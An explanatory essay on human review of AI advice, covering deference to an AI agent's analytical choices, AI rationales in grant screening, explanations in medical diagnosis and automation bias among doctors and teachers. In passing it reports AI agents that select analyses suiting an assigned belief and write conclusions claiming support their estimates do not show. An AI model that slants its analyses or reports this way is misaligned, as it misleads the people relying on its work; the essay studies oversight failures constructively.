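There is a good case that the participants behaved sensibly. Both options were defensible, so following the agent on any one decision introduced no error, and weighing two acceptable measures of productivity would have left less time to check the code. The agent also seems to have been capable. IT之家 reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65.

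That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the people who worked without AI chose to. They may have differed from the others in skill, effort or understanding of the task. The farm data had the same self-selection problem. Still, the gap is wide enough that the agent probably prevented some errors, and an analyst who refused its help to stay independent could easily end up with a worse report.

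The agent helped the analyst and influenced her at the same time, which made the influence harder to deal with. An analyst can accept an agent's code without accepting its choice of outcome measure, but only if she notices that the two are separate. The four decisions also mattered when taken together, since they largely determined what the board would hear. Unlike the analyst, the board never agreed to let a coin decide. It hired an expert because it assumed she would use her judgment where the evidence didn't settle a question. A reader of the report who knew that the answer changed with the weighting could at least ask about it. Turner wants to be able to explain, before signing an analysis, how its conclusions would change under other choices. That is the better standard here, because an analyst can meet it whether or not she followed the agent.

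The distinction between formal and real authority, an older idea from the economics of organisations, helps explain why an expert can sign off on every decision but have little influence over it. Formal authority is the right to decide, while real authority is effective control over what the decision will be. Heil (2026), in *The Human-in-the-Loop Illusion*, discusses the trial together with an essay by Nicolai Foss that applies this distinction to the human reviewer.

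The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole developed the distinction in the 1990s with a model of a boss and a subordinate, each of whom may or may not have found out which project is best. The boss makes her own choice if she knows. If only the subordinate knows, she accepts the subordinate's proposal, provided their interests are close enough, because otherwise she would have to choose blindly or do nothing. If *E* is the probability that the boss is informed and *e* the probability that the subordinate is, the subordinate holds real authority with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. A boss who signs off on every decision but informs herself about only 30% of them, and whose subordinate is informed about 90%, has handed over control of 63%.

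The farm agent had a proposal for every decision, so *e* was in effect 1, and its real authority depended only on how often the analyst had a view of her own. On this reading, the 72-point effect means that participants kept real authority over a little more than a quarter of the analytical decisions. The model treats such deference as reasonable, which is consistent with the argument that the participants acted reasonably. It fits less well with the participants who took a side and then switched, because a boss in the model who has made up her mind cannot be persuaded to change it. The model also assumes that the subordinate knows something useful, but the agent's position carried no information about which option was better, and the participants had no way to know this.

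Ruth thought the home-care refusal was wrong but could not reject it on the form. The farm analysts had the opposite problem, because they had full power to act but often had no independently formed view. A UK parliamentary committee has asked for both. According to Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, the committee argued that a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach a view that the system's output has not simply shaped. Crick adds that the reviewer also needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. An auditor can check for permission and power by reading the procedure, but it is much harder to establish that the reviewer formed an independent view, since even the reviewer's own explanation is poor evidence of that.

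### Remedies that nobody has tested

Herdağdelen and colleagues propose that agents present the best argument for each option, or ask for the user's view before giving their own. They also suggest marking decision points during the work and encouraging analysts to state their assumptions. They think organisations should determine which decisions need a person's own judgment and set aside time for those. The trial tested none of these proposals. It randomised which side the agent took, and no group had an agent that took both sides or neither.

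The results give some reason for caution about asking users for their view first, a form of decide-first procedure. People who had taken a side before the agent contradicted them still gave way 60% of the time. The overall rate was 86%, so committing to a view may have helped, but people who volunteer an early opinion are probably more confident to begin with. If users are asked first and the agent then argues for only one option, they may simply abandon their view.

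Presenting both sides gives reviewers the missing alternative, but it is hard to do for a whole analysis because real projects involve far more than five decisions. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), which compares how AI agents analyse the same social-science question, tracks 193 decisions. No analyst will read the best case for each side of 193 choices, so someone has to select the important ones. If the agent selects them, it can influence the result by treating some choices as routine.

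The client can also settle some questions before the agent starts. One experiment in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) examined how the framing of a medical question affected an agent's choice of analysis. The researchers then told the agent exactly which effect to estimate and, in a further version, which measurements came after the exposure and so did not belong in the calculation. They conclude that such clear signals may reduce framing effects. If the Greenfields board had asked for the gain per dollar across all its members, counting each farm equally, that one sentence would have settled three of the four analytical decisions. This works only for clients who already know which choices matter, and many clients hire an analyst because they don't know.

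### When many teams use the same agent

The agent in the trial leaned at random, so its influence at least differed from one analyst to the next, but real agents do not lean at random. KIberblick reports that the agent, when run without hidden instructions, chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If it had chosen by coin flip, any particular set of five would have come up in about 3% of runs.

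An agent with consistent preferences could produce a false consensus among the teams that use it. Suppose two teams independently analyse the Greenfields data with this agent, and each follows the agent's usual preference 86% of the time. They will agree on any one analytical decision about 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²), and on all four about 33% of the time. Two teams that chose at random would agree on all four only 6% of the time. The 86% figure assumes that an agent's ordinary preferences are as persuasive as the ones the researchers assigned, which is probably too pessimistic, and human teams with similar training would agree more often than chance even without AI. Still, using the same agent would make agreement more likely. A board that received two matching reports would take the second as confirmation of the first, when both might reflect the same model's preference.

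Independent analysis is valuable mainly because analysts differ. When several teams reach different answers from the same data, their disagreement shows how much the result depends on choices that no single report would mention. If the teams all use the same AI agent, they can end up agreeing even though the result is still uncertain. Anthropic, introducing a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists, warns that AI's "distinctive analytical choices could stamp our collective understanding" of society. The concern also applies to AI safety research, where evaluators may use a model to help judge models of the same family.

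The effect can begin before a person sees any result. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) gave AI agents the same data but opposing prior beliefs, in political science, public health, psychology and biology. The agents often reported opposite conclusions. They tried different analyses, then tended to select final ones that suited their assigned belief. Agents that all start from the same belief could presumably converge, leaving every team to choose from a similar set of results.

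Using agents from different developers might restore some independence. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?*, the researchers told agents to look for the defensible analysis that best supported a hypothesis. The agents changed different modelling decisions, with practically no correlation between their changes (r = −0.06). But this result only covers how agents react to an instruction, and their ordinary preferences could still overlap. Anyone who checks for overlap should also read the agents' written conclusions, because one agent's estimates barely changed under the instruction while its conclusions almost always claimed support for the hypothesis.

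## Screening proposals with and without the AI's written reasons

The analysts usually followed the farm agent, which gave honest arguments for its proposals. Yet designers and regulators often count on reasons to prevent blind reliance, assuming that a reviewer who can see why a system recommends something will more easily notice when it is wrong. The farm trial could not test that assumption, because no group received the agent's proposals without its arguments. A field experiment at MIT Solve, a platform that supports ventures with a social purpose, could test it, because some participants saw only an AI's recommendations and others saw the same recommendations with written reasons.

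In MIT Solve's annual competitions, which offer up to $1 million in funding, screeners first decide which applications meet a minimum standard. *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, a 2024 working paper by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, describes how 228 people screened 48 real applications to that year's Global Health Equity Challenge. Of these, 72 counted as experts because they were employees, sponsors or reviewers of MIT Solve, and the other 156 were community screeners without that connection. They all used a rubric with both objective criteria, which a screener could settle from facts, and subjective ones, which called for an opinion.

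GPT-4, an older language model that newer ones have surpassed, recommended passing or failing each application and named the criteria behind each recommendation to fail. Screeners worked without AI, with the recommendation only ("black box" AI), or with the recommendation and a written rationale ("narrative" AI). Each screener worked in two of these three conditions, on randomly drawn applications. They made 3,002 decisions in total, about 13 per screener and 63 per application.

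Lane and colleagues stress that a language model produces both its recommendation and its reasons by predicting text. GPT-4's rationale was therefore a plausible case for its verdict rather than a record of how it reached the verdict, and may reveal nothing about that process. A screener could still treat the rationale as a colleague's argument and check it against the application.

### Equal agreement, fewer good overrides

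Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's account of the research, reports that both groups with AI agreed with the AI's recommendations about 75% of the time. Screeners without AI, who did not see the recommendations, made the same decisions 54% of the time. The recommendations therefore shifted about 21 decisions in every 100, and most of the agreement would have happened without them. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar figure of 19%, probably meaning percentage points.

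To judge whether these shifts were improvements, the researchers compared the decisions with those of an independent panel of four experts. Screeners who saw only the recommendation came closer to the panel than screeners without AI. Adding the reasons brought no further improvement, and it led screeners to accept the AI's mistaken rejections much more often. Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, gives figures in ESSEC Knowledge's *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*, a business-school podcast. When the AI wrongly recommended rejecting an application that the experts rated highly, screeners without the reasons overrode it 80% of the time, compared with 40% for screeners with the reasons.

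| | No AI | Recommendation only | Recommendation with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that matched the AI's recommendation | 54% | about 75% | about 75% |
| Wrong AI rejections that screeners overrode | – | 80% | 40% |
| Over-reliance on wrong AI rejections | – | 20% | 60% |

If these figures are right, screeners who saw only the recommendation overrode it in about 25% of all cases but in 80% of the cases where it rejected a good application, so they were choosing their overrides well. Screeners who also read the reasons overrode the recommendation about as often overall but reversed the rejection of half as many good applications.

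The 2024 draft suggests how reasons could have increased compliance, as the researchers state, even though the totals were equal. Reasons made no difference when the AI recommended passing an application or failing it on objective criteria. When it recommended failing an application on subjective criteria, screeners followed it 12 percentage points more often if they had the reasons. If such recommendations made up a quarter of the total, overall agreement would rise by only three points, a difference that could easily go unnoticed when the totals are given as "roughly 75%".

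According to Okoone, reasons also reduced the opposite mistake of letting weak applications through. This is a poor trade in a first round, because later judges will review a weak application that gets through, but nobody will reconsider a good one that the screener rejected, and MIT Solve will probably never learn what it lost. The researchers suggest that people give negative information more weight and find a rejection easier to justify, since it commits nobody to anything. The council officer is in a similar position, because refusing home care costs the council nothing that day and the justification is already written.

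Experts were no better than community screeners at resisting the AI's reasons. Boussioux says in Foster School of Business' *AI in the Driver's Seat?* that experts examined the AI's suggestions more critically, apparently looking for proof, but that this usually led them to agree. The extra scrutiny also meant that the AI did not speed up their work. Mouse-tracking data in the 2024 draft is more encouraging. Screeners who clicked more on the AI's objective reasons for failing an application were more likely to override the AI, especially when they had the written rationale. But people who already disagreed may have clicked more to collect arguments, so the clicks may not have caused the overrides.

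The size of the fall from 80% to 40% is uncertain. Ayoubi gave the figures in an interview without saying how many decisions they cover. There were only 48 applications, so the AI can have wrongly rejected only a limited number, and a few unusually persuasive rationales could account for much of the effect. The AI also counts as wrong when four experts disagreed with it, on a question where experts often disagree with each other. The direction is more certain, because the researchers report an increase in wrongly rejected applications in each of their later accounts.

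### How the researchers' reading changed

The research team presented the same experiment differently over two years. In the title of the 2024 draft, they asked whether narrative AI had an advantage, and they reported that screeners followed its recommendations more often. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary, *The Future of Decision-Making*, called the narrative version "particularly effective", especially for subjective criteria, because the rationale made the suggestions more credible. Both texts also warned that screeners might accept a persuasive rationale uncritically, but neither presented this as the main result.

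The latest published version, a 2025 information-systems conference paper with "oversight paradox" in its title, reported that explanations meant to strengthen human judgment had increased reliance on the AI without improving decisions. It also reported that both AI conditions still did better than people working alone. By contrast, the abstract for a November 2026 seminar hosted by the innovation research group TECHNIS states that recommendations alone improved decisions but recommendations with narratives did not, because the narratives led people to reject too many good ideas. It attributes this to persuasive text replacing independent verification.

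The earlier draft's abstract described what screeners did with the AI's advice, and its introduction contrasted creative evaluation with tasks that have a correct answer. In the later versions, the researchers scored decisions against the expert panel. This comparison showed that the extra compliance, which had looked like an advantage, caused errors. An organisation that sees acceptance rise after launching an AI system that explains its recommendations, but has no benchmark, cannot tell whether the extra acceptance is causing errors, just as the research team could not in 2024.

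The 2025 and 2026 abstracts differ on whether screeners given the AI's reasons did better than screeners with no AI, perhaps because of a new analysis or a different measure of quality. Both report that people made decisions at least as good without the written reasons as with them, which is the finding that matters most for designing a review.

Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes the newer paper on an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people feel they understand a decision because they have read a convincing rationale. That would explain why reviewers overrode the AI less often when they saw its reasons. A reviewer who sees only "fail" next to an application she likes has to reread it to work out why, whereas a written rationale gives her an answer without rereading.

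### Explanations that persuade in both directions

Medical students showed a similar pattern on diagnoses that had correct answers. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (2025), Khanna, Wang and colleagues had 257 students make 3,855 diagnostic decisions and paid them for accuracy. Adding explanations to the AI's advice raised the students' accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. The explanations made both good and bad advice more persuasive.

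Explanations can still raise average accuracy, since most AI advice is right. If the AI is right in a share *p* of cases, explanations change average accuracy by 4.3 × *p* − 4.6 × (1 − *p*) points, which is positive whenever *p* exceeds about 52%. For an AI that is right 90% of the time, the gain is about 3.4 points. A hospital that cared only about average accuracy should show the explanations. But the gain comes from students following the AI more closely, and the hospital could get a larger gain by letting the AI decide alone. If it employs reviewers to catch the 10% of cases where the AI is wrong, the explanations make them worse at catching those errors.

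Explanations hurt the best students most. Competent participants with an appropriate degree of uncertainty were 12.4 points less accurate with explanations when the AI was wrong, while overconfident novices gained 9.9 points on balance. In the earlier British reanalysis, software that helped weaker mammogram readers also hurt the six best readers most.

In other experiments, even correct explanations did not clearly help. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading explanations significantly reduced the students' accuracy, and correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. If correct explanations bring no gain, the explanations are not worthwhile however accurate the AI is, although a trial of this size could have missed a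 gain of four points. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) varied how persuasive the explanations were. The explanations somewhat increased reliance on the AI's predictions but left accuracy about the same, with early signs that the more persuasive ones did harm.

A study of skin images gives another reason why persuasion can do harm even when the AI is good overall. *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (DHInsights, 2026) describes the study, whose participants were primary care physicians and lay people. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, the AI outperformed people when signs of disease were subtle, but people did better when an image had atypical features or contained unrelated artefacts. A person who defers more on every image does better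 on the first kind and worse on the second, where the reviewer was most useful.

The format of the advice may matter more than whether it comes with an explanation. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared a single combined recommendation with separate advice for each type of data, each with and without a written explanation. Explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, or two to four percentage points. This is the most favourable recent result for written reasons, but the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.00 to 1.33, so the true effect could be close to zero. The researchers also warn that the gain is not evidence that people became better at telling right advice from wrong.

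Still, explanations did not measurably reduce participants' overrides of wrong advice, but splitting the advice by type of data did. The first result is some evidence that explanations do not always reduce correct overrides. The second suggests that more detailed advice does not always help people check it.

Reviewers also have limited attention, and an explanation uses some of it. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked the eyes of people who used an AI to plan nurses' shifts. Participants said they valued the explanations, and their gaze moved towards them and away from the shift plan they had to decide on. The explanations did not change how many of the AI's suggestions they accepted or make them more confident. Three participants never noticed the explanations and two found them too wordy, so a better design might have had more effect. But the eye movements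 are direct evidence that people read explanations in the time they would otherwise have spent checking, which the other studies only infer.

### Mazes, and the cost of checking

These studies don't prove that explanations cannot help, because most of the explanations they tested did not make the AI's answer much easier to check. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023) that people decide how much to engage with an explanation by weighing the effort against the benefit. They have no reason to engage if checking the explanation takes as much effort as doing the original task.

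Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* illustrates this with an earlier experiment on reading comprehension. The AI summarised a passage and explained its summary, and people could check it by reading the passage or by studying the summary and explanation. Both methods were equally hard, so unsurprisingly many people used neither and accepted the answer.

Vasconcelos and colleagues chose mazes for their experiments because checking an explanation can be much easier than solving the maze. Across five studies, 731 participants tried to find the way out of mazes with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants saw only the exit that the AI proposed. Others also saw a highlighted route to that exit, which crossed a wall when the AI was wrong. These participants could check the answer by following the route, without searching the dead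 ends.

In the first study, the researchers varied the difficulty of the maze. The highlighted route made little difference on easy mazes, which participants could solve themselves about as quickly as they could follow the route. On the hardest mazes, solving took much longer than following the route, and participants who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers than those who saw only the proposed exit. The next two studies varied the explanation, and over-reliance depended on how hard the explanation was to follow. In the fourth, a larger reward for correct answers reduced over-reliance. The fifth measured the monetary value participants placed on different explanations, and its results were also consistent with people weighing costs and benefits.

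These findings suggest that over-reliance is not a fixed weakness of human thinking, because similar participants accepted more or fewer wrong answers depending on how much work a check required and how much it paid. The MIT Solve screeners could check the AI's rationale only by reading the application, which they had to do anyway, so Vasconcelos and colleagues would not have expected the rationale to help. But solving a maze differs from screening applications, because a maze has exactly one right answer and needs no specialist knowledge, and the participants had nothing else to do.

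*In Search of Verifiability* (Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, 2024) reviews studies in which people made decisions with AI advice. It argues that an explanation improves those decisions only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. An explanation may be easy to understand, or faithfully describe how the model works, without making the answer easier to verify. For example, a chart may accurately show that a loan model gave most weight to income, but the loan officer can't tell from it whether this applicant will repay. Fok and Weld are pessimistic about how often explanations can help with verification, because many tasks offer no quick way to verify an answer, whatever the explanation.

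The MIT Solve results fit this rule better than they first appear to. Written reasons had extra influence only on subjective criteria, such as originality, where screeners could look up nothing that would settle the question. For objective criteria, they could look up the relevant fact. On this reading, reasons do the most harm where a reviewer can't check them. But this comparison was not the researchers' main test of verifiability, and subjective criteria differ from objective ones in other ways, such as how confident people feel about their own opinion.

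### When a check is worth making

A check is worth making when the chance of a flaw, multiplied by the chance of catching it and by the loss it would cause, exceeds the cost of checking. Suppose that 2% of an AI's recommendations are flawed, a check catches 60% of flaws, and each uncaught flaw causes a loss of £1,000. The check is then worth 0.02 × 0.6 × £1,000 = £12. If it takes £15 of the reviewer's time, a reviewer who weighs costs sensibly will skip it.

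| What the reviewer sees | Perceived chance of a flaw | Value of a check | Cost of a check | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 2% | £12 | £15 | No |
| Reasons that make checking cheaper | 2% | £12 | £5 | Yes |
| Reasons that also reassure the reviewer | 0.5% | £3 | £5 | No |

If the AI's reasons cut the cost of checking to £5, much as the highlighted route made checking easier in a hard maze, the check becomes worthwhile. But if the same reasons sound so competent that the reviewer now puts the chance of a flaw at 0.5%, the check seems worth only £3, and she skips it again. At £5, she will check only if she believes that more than about 0.8% of recommendations are flawed. An explanation therefore helps only if the effort it saves encourages checking more than its reassurance discourages it.

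A reviewer who is reassured by an AI's reasons and checks it less is responding correctly if systems that give reasons make fewer errors. At MIT Solve, however, the recommendations were the same with and without the reasons, so the reasons could not have indicated a more accurate AI.

More accurate AI makes checks harder to justify. If the share of flawed recommendations falls from 2% to 1%, the check in the example is worth £6 instead of £12, and the loss from each flaw would have to reach £2,500 before a £15 check paid for itself. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research on incentives by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, which similarly concludes that as AI systems fail less often, organisations may find it harder and more expensive to motivate people to oversee them.

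The calculation also assumes that the reviewer cares about the whole loss. In the home-care case, the applicant suffers most of the harm, and the officer might feel a tenth of it, through a complaint or a bad conscience. A check worth £12 to everyone together would then be worth £1.20 to the officer, less than even the cheaper check costs. An explanation alone cannot solve that problem, which may be why a larger reward reduced over-reliance in the mazes.

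In practice, people do not do this arithmetic, and the model leaves out habit, fatigue and failure to notice. Students in the cockpit simulator missed unannounced events that they could have caught with a glance. The model is still useful for predicting whether a design change will make reviewers more or less likely to check, but not how many will.

The wider literature supports the part about effort but contains an apparent contradiction. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experimental and other quantitative studies from 2015 to 2025, with 19,774 participants. They conclude that explanations may make a system more acceptable to users but are often not enough to improve accuracy or reduce automation bias. Highly technical or demanding explanations can reinforce misplaced trust, and so can simplistic ones, particularly among less experienced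 professionals who know little about AI.

Romeo and Conti also report that people were less complacent about wrong recommendations when they put more effort into verifying them. This is consistent with the maze result, where complacency fell when checking required less effort, because an easier check can lead people to make checks they would otherwise skip. An earlier review that Romeo and Conti cite found that people are more likely to trust an automated system unduly when it is harder to verify. If a designer responded to Romeo and Conti's conclusion by making verification more laborious, reviewers would probably do less of it unless the procedure forced them to.

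The review is limited because Romeo and Conti excluded conference proceedings, where human-computer interaction researchers publish much of their work, and treated automation bias and complacency as interchangeable. Their recommendation that explanations should prompt people to verify independently is sensible, but they drew it from the studies they reviewed and did not test it.

### A cheap check can crowd out a better one

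The case for an explanation is therefore strongest when a reviewer can check it much faster than she could do the task, and when a correct explanation guarantees a correct answer. The highlighted route through a maze has both properties. If it leads from the start to the exit without crossing a wall, the answer is right, whatever the rest of the maze looks like.

The officer can quickly confirm each reason for refusing home care, especially if the screen links to the page it cites, but the refusal can still be wrong because of the hospital letter. Most decisions about people are like this. A diagnosis can fit every symptom on the screen and still be wrong because a symptom is missing from the screen, and an application can meet each criterion in the rationale while the rationale omits the application's best idea.

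When an AI's reasons are easy to verify, reviewers can catch fewer omissions. Suppose that 1% of the council's AI recommendations misstate a document, another 1% leave out an important one, and each flaw costs £1,500. Searching the whole file costs £15 and catches 60% of both kinds. If the assistant gives no reasons, the search saves an average of 0.02 × 0.6 × £1,500 = £18, so the officer searches.

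Now suppose that the assistant adds reasons with links to its sources. Following the links costs £5 and catches 90% of the misstatements but none of the omissions. This check is worth £13.50, so the officer makes it. If she finds nothing wrong, the chance of a remaining flaw is about 1.1%, and searching the whole file is now worth only about £10, so she doesn't search it. In 1,000 recommendations, 11 flawed ones get through instead of eight, and ten of them contain omissions, up from four.

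On these invented figures, the linked reasons are still efficient, because they save £10 of time per case and add only £4.50 in losses. But the council keeps the saved time while the applicants bear the losses. The officer also made no error of judgment, since she checked everything worth checking.

Explanations could instead make omissions easier to find. Okoone reports that the MIT Solve researchers suggest showing reasons for accepting and for rejecting each proposal, stating the model's uncertainty, and inviting people to disagree. The reasons against the recommendation might mention the hospital letter, and so might a second AI that criticises the first one's recommendation, but either could leave it out for the same reason the assistant did. The assistant's software could also list every document in the file with its date and mark the ones the recommendation cites. The officer would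 then see an unmarked hospital letter, newer than anything the assistant had quoted, without opening the file.

If reading such a list cost £2 and exposed half of the omissions, it would be worth £7.50 in the example, and a sensible officer would read it even after verifying every reason. The list has to come from the filing system, because a list written by the assistant could omit the same letter. Even the filing system's list wouldn't reveal the gap if the hospital had never sent the letter. The officer would then have to know that a fall usually leads to one.

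## Doctors given flawed AI diagnoses: training, warnings and expertise

It takes professional knowledge to know that a fall usually leads to a hospital letter, and doctors have more such knowledge than most people who review AI recommendations. They know which findings go with which illness, so they should notice when a diagnosis leaves a finding unexplained. If training or expertise protects reviewers from plausible but flawed advice, it should protect doctors.

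Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, Ayesha Ali and colleagues tested for automation bias in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, in a randomised trial reported as *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual resources. Half of the doctors received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Looking at the recommendations was optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

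The trial's registry entry, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the errors as "subtle yet clinically significant" and says trained doctors should be able to identify them. In an invented example of such an error, a woman has a slight fever, shortness of breath and one swollen calf a few days after a long flight. The recommendation puts pneumonia first and correctly cites the fever and breathlessness, but it omits the swollen calf, a sign that a blood clot may have travelled to her lungs. The registry entry also calls the errors hallucinations, the usual word for things a model makes up, so some may have been false statements rather than omissions.

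For each case in Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Trust or Verify?* (2025), doctors named three possible diagnoses, listed findings for and against them, chose the most likely and proposed up to three next steps. The final choice earned at most two points, so the total score mostly reflects the reasoning that led to it. Three doctors scored the answers without knowing which group had written them.

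Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those given the flawed set scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.3 to 19.7. The first group chose the right diagnosis in 90.5% of cases and the second in 76.1%, and the adjusted gap was 18.3 points.

These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the flawed recommendations lowered the average by about 28 points on the cases where they appeared. On the same assumption, doctors seem to have reached the right diagnosis in roughly 60% of those cases despite the errors.

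Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, that the trial cannot show that the course failed, because every participant had taken it. Untrained doctors might have lost the same 14 points, or 30. The trial shows only that a large effect remained after 20 hours of training. It also had no group working without ChatGPT, so part of the gap may exist because the second group missed out on help, not because it was harmed.

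### A traffic light set by three models

A course gives doctors general advice and leaves them to decide when to apply it. In a second trial, the same group tested a warning that appeared with each recommendation (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*). They gave 72 doctors trained in AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. This time, every doctor received three wrong recommendations. Half of the doctors saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and a numerical rating and a coloured light beside each recommendation.

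In the plan that Lahore University of Management Sciences registered for the trial, three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averaged the ratings to set the color of the light. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%. For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 90% and the models rate a recommendation at 95%, 85% and 75%, the average is 85% and the doctor sees a red light.

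Doctors with the nudge scored 7.6 points higher, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. This figure again averages cases with sound and flawed recommendations, which the nudge may have affected differently. Half of the trial's recommendations were flawed, so if the nudge made no difference on the sound cases, it added about 15 points on the flawed ones. But a gain of 20 points on flawed cases and a loss of 5 on sound ones would produce almost the same average. In a clinic where one recommendation in twenty is flawed, this second pattern would lower doctors' average score, because they would lose 5 points on nineteen cases for every one on which they gained 20.

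Doctors already fail to use some good AI advice, so the risk of losing more is real. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 doctors worked through complex cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Nobody measured why the doctors gained so little. They may have asked poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions, and a warning would make them dismiss more correct suggestions.

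There is still reason to expect a light to help more than a general reminder. In the cockpit experiments, adding the word "Verify" to an aid's instructions had no effect, perhaps because it appeared whether the instruction was right or wrong. A light that changes from case to case shows the doctor where a check is most likely to find an error. But the trial did not test the light separately from the accuracy figure, so either could have produced the gain.

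The larger doubt is whether the light would turn red for a model's own mistakes. The researchers wrote the errors in this trial, so there was no particular reason for the three rating models to share them. But models share some of the errors they make on their own. All the leading models that Marcoccia and colleagues tried failed the same question about a film, and on a question like that, three models could all confidently rate a wrong answer as correct. A doctor who had learned to relax at green or orange would be less likely to catch the error.

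### Would a colleague's wrong advice do the same harm?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that the first trial should not be read as evidence about AI, because wrong information harms diagnosis whatever its source. The trial cannot rule this out, since both groups got their advice from ChatGPT and only its correctness differed. Testing whether the source matters would require giving doctors the same advice and changing only who they are told it came from.

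In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) asked 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine to diagnose eight chest X-rays each. The doctors received written advice on every case, which was accurate in six cases and inaccurate in two. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but half of the doctors believed it came from an AI system called CHEST-AI, and the other half believed it came from an experienced radiologist, Dr S. Johnson.

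Inaccurate advice made diagnoses much worse, and the label made no significant difference. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought an AI had written it, but they followed it just as much. Their ratings were a poor guide to what they did, as were the pilots' questionnaire answers about the fire alert.

This supports the objection, with two limitations. Gaube and colleagues told both groups that their source performed as well as experts in the field. That isolates the effect of the source being a machine, but removes any effect of people believing that machines are more accurate or less accurate than humans. Each doctor also saw only two pieces of wrong advice, so the study could have missed a small difference.

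A much larger experiment did find one. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a grade of 5 out of 10. The exercise had five answers, and an on-screen list showed which were correct. Some teachers saw four correct answers, so the fair grade was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. Others saw one correct answer, so the fair grade was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. The researchers randomly attributed the 5 to a colleague or to an AI grader.

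When the original grade was too harsh, teachers' own grades were an average of 1.38 points away from the fair grade if they thought a colleague had set the original, and 1.58 points away if they thought an AI had. After adjustment, the difference was 0.30 points, or 22% of the 1.38-point gap. If hardly anyone gave more than the fair grade of 8, teachers raised the original 5 to an average of about 6.6 when they thought it came from a colleague and about 6.4 when they thought it came from an AI. When the original grade was too lenient, who they thought had set it made no significant difference.

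The source of a proposed grade can matter, but much less than the error in it. Teachers fell well short of the fair grade even when they were correcting a colleague and had the answer in front of them. No group graded the exercise without a proposed grade, so some of that shortfall may reflect the teachers' own ideas of a fair grade. The result points in the same direction as the MIT Solve experiment, where an AI's written reasons had extra influence when it recommended rejection.

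Goulas and colleagues attribute more than half of the label's effect to teachers seeing the harsh AI as competent. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself, because teachers gave their opinion of the grader only after choosing a grade, and on average they rated the AI as less able than the human colleague in both versions of the task.

The extra deference to a harsh AI appeared among teachers who described themselves as good with technology and among those with a higher degree, but was close to zero among other teachers. Some of these comparisons are too imprecise to prove a difference between the groups. They are still relevant to training, because they don't support the hope that familiarity with technology makes people better at correcting it.

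Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu therefore seem to be mostly right about the psychology, but AI advice may still be more dangerous than a colleague's. Gaube and colleagues note that doctors typically ask a colleague after looking at a case themselves, and that they can argue with the answer. Software may give advice on every case before the doctor has formed an opinion. A widely used model that is wrong about one kind of X-ray could also mislead doctors in hundreds of hospitals in the same way, whereas a colleague who makes that mistake misleads only a few people nearby.

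### What persuades a doctor who has already decided

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) found that whether doctors gave way to an AI depended on whether its answer looked well supported, which suggests that the machine's authority was not what persuaded them. In the study, 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries answered 736 questions in total. They recorded their own answer to each question before seeing the answer of CORA, an assistant that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. They then judged whether each citation supported CORA's answer, and could change their own.

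| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA's answer | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: doctor switched to CORA's answer | 77% (93 of 121) | 34% (17 of 50) |
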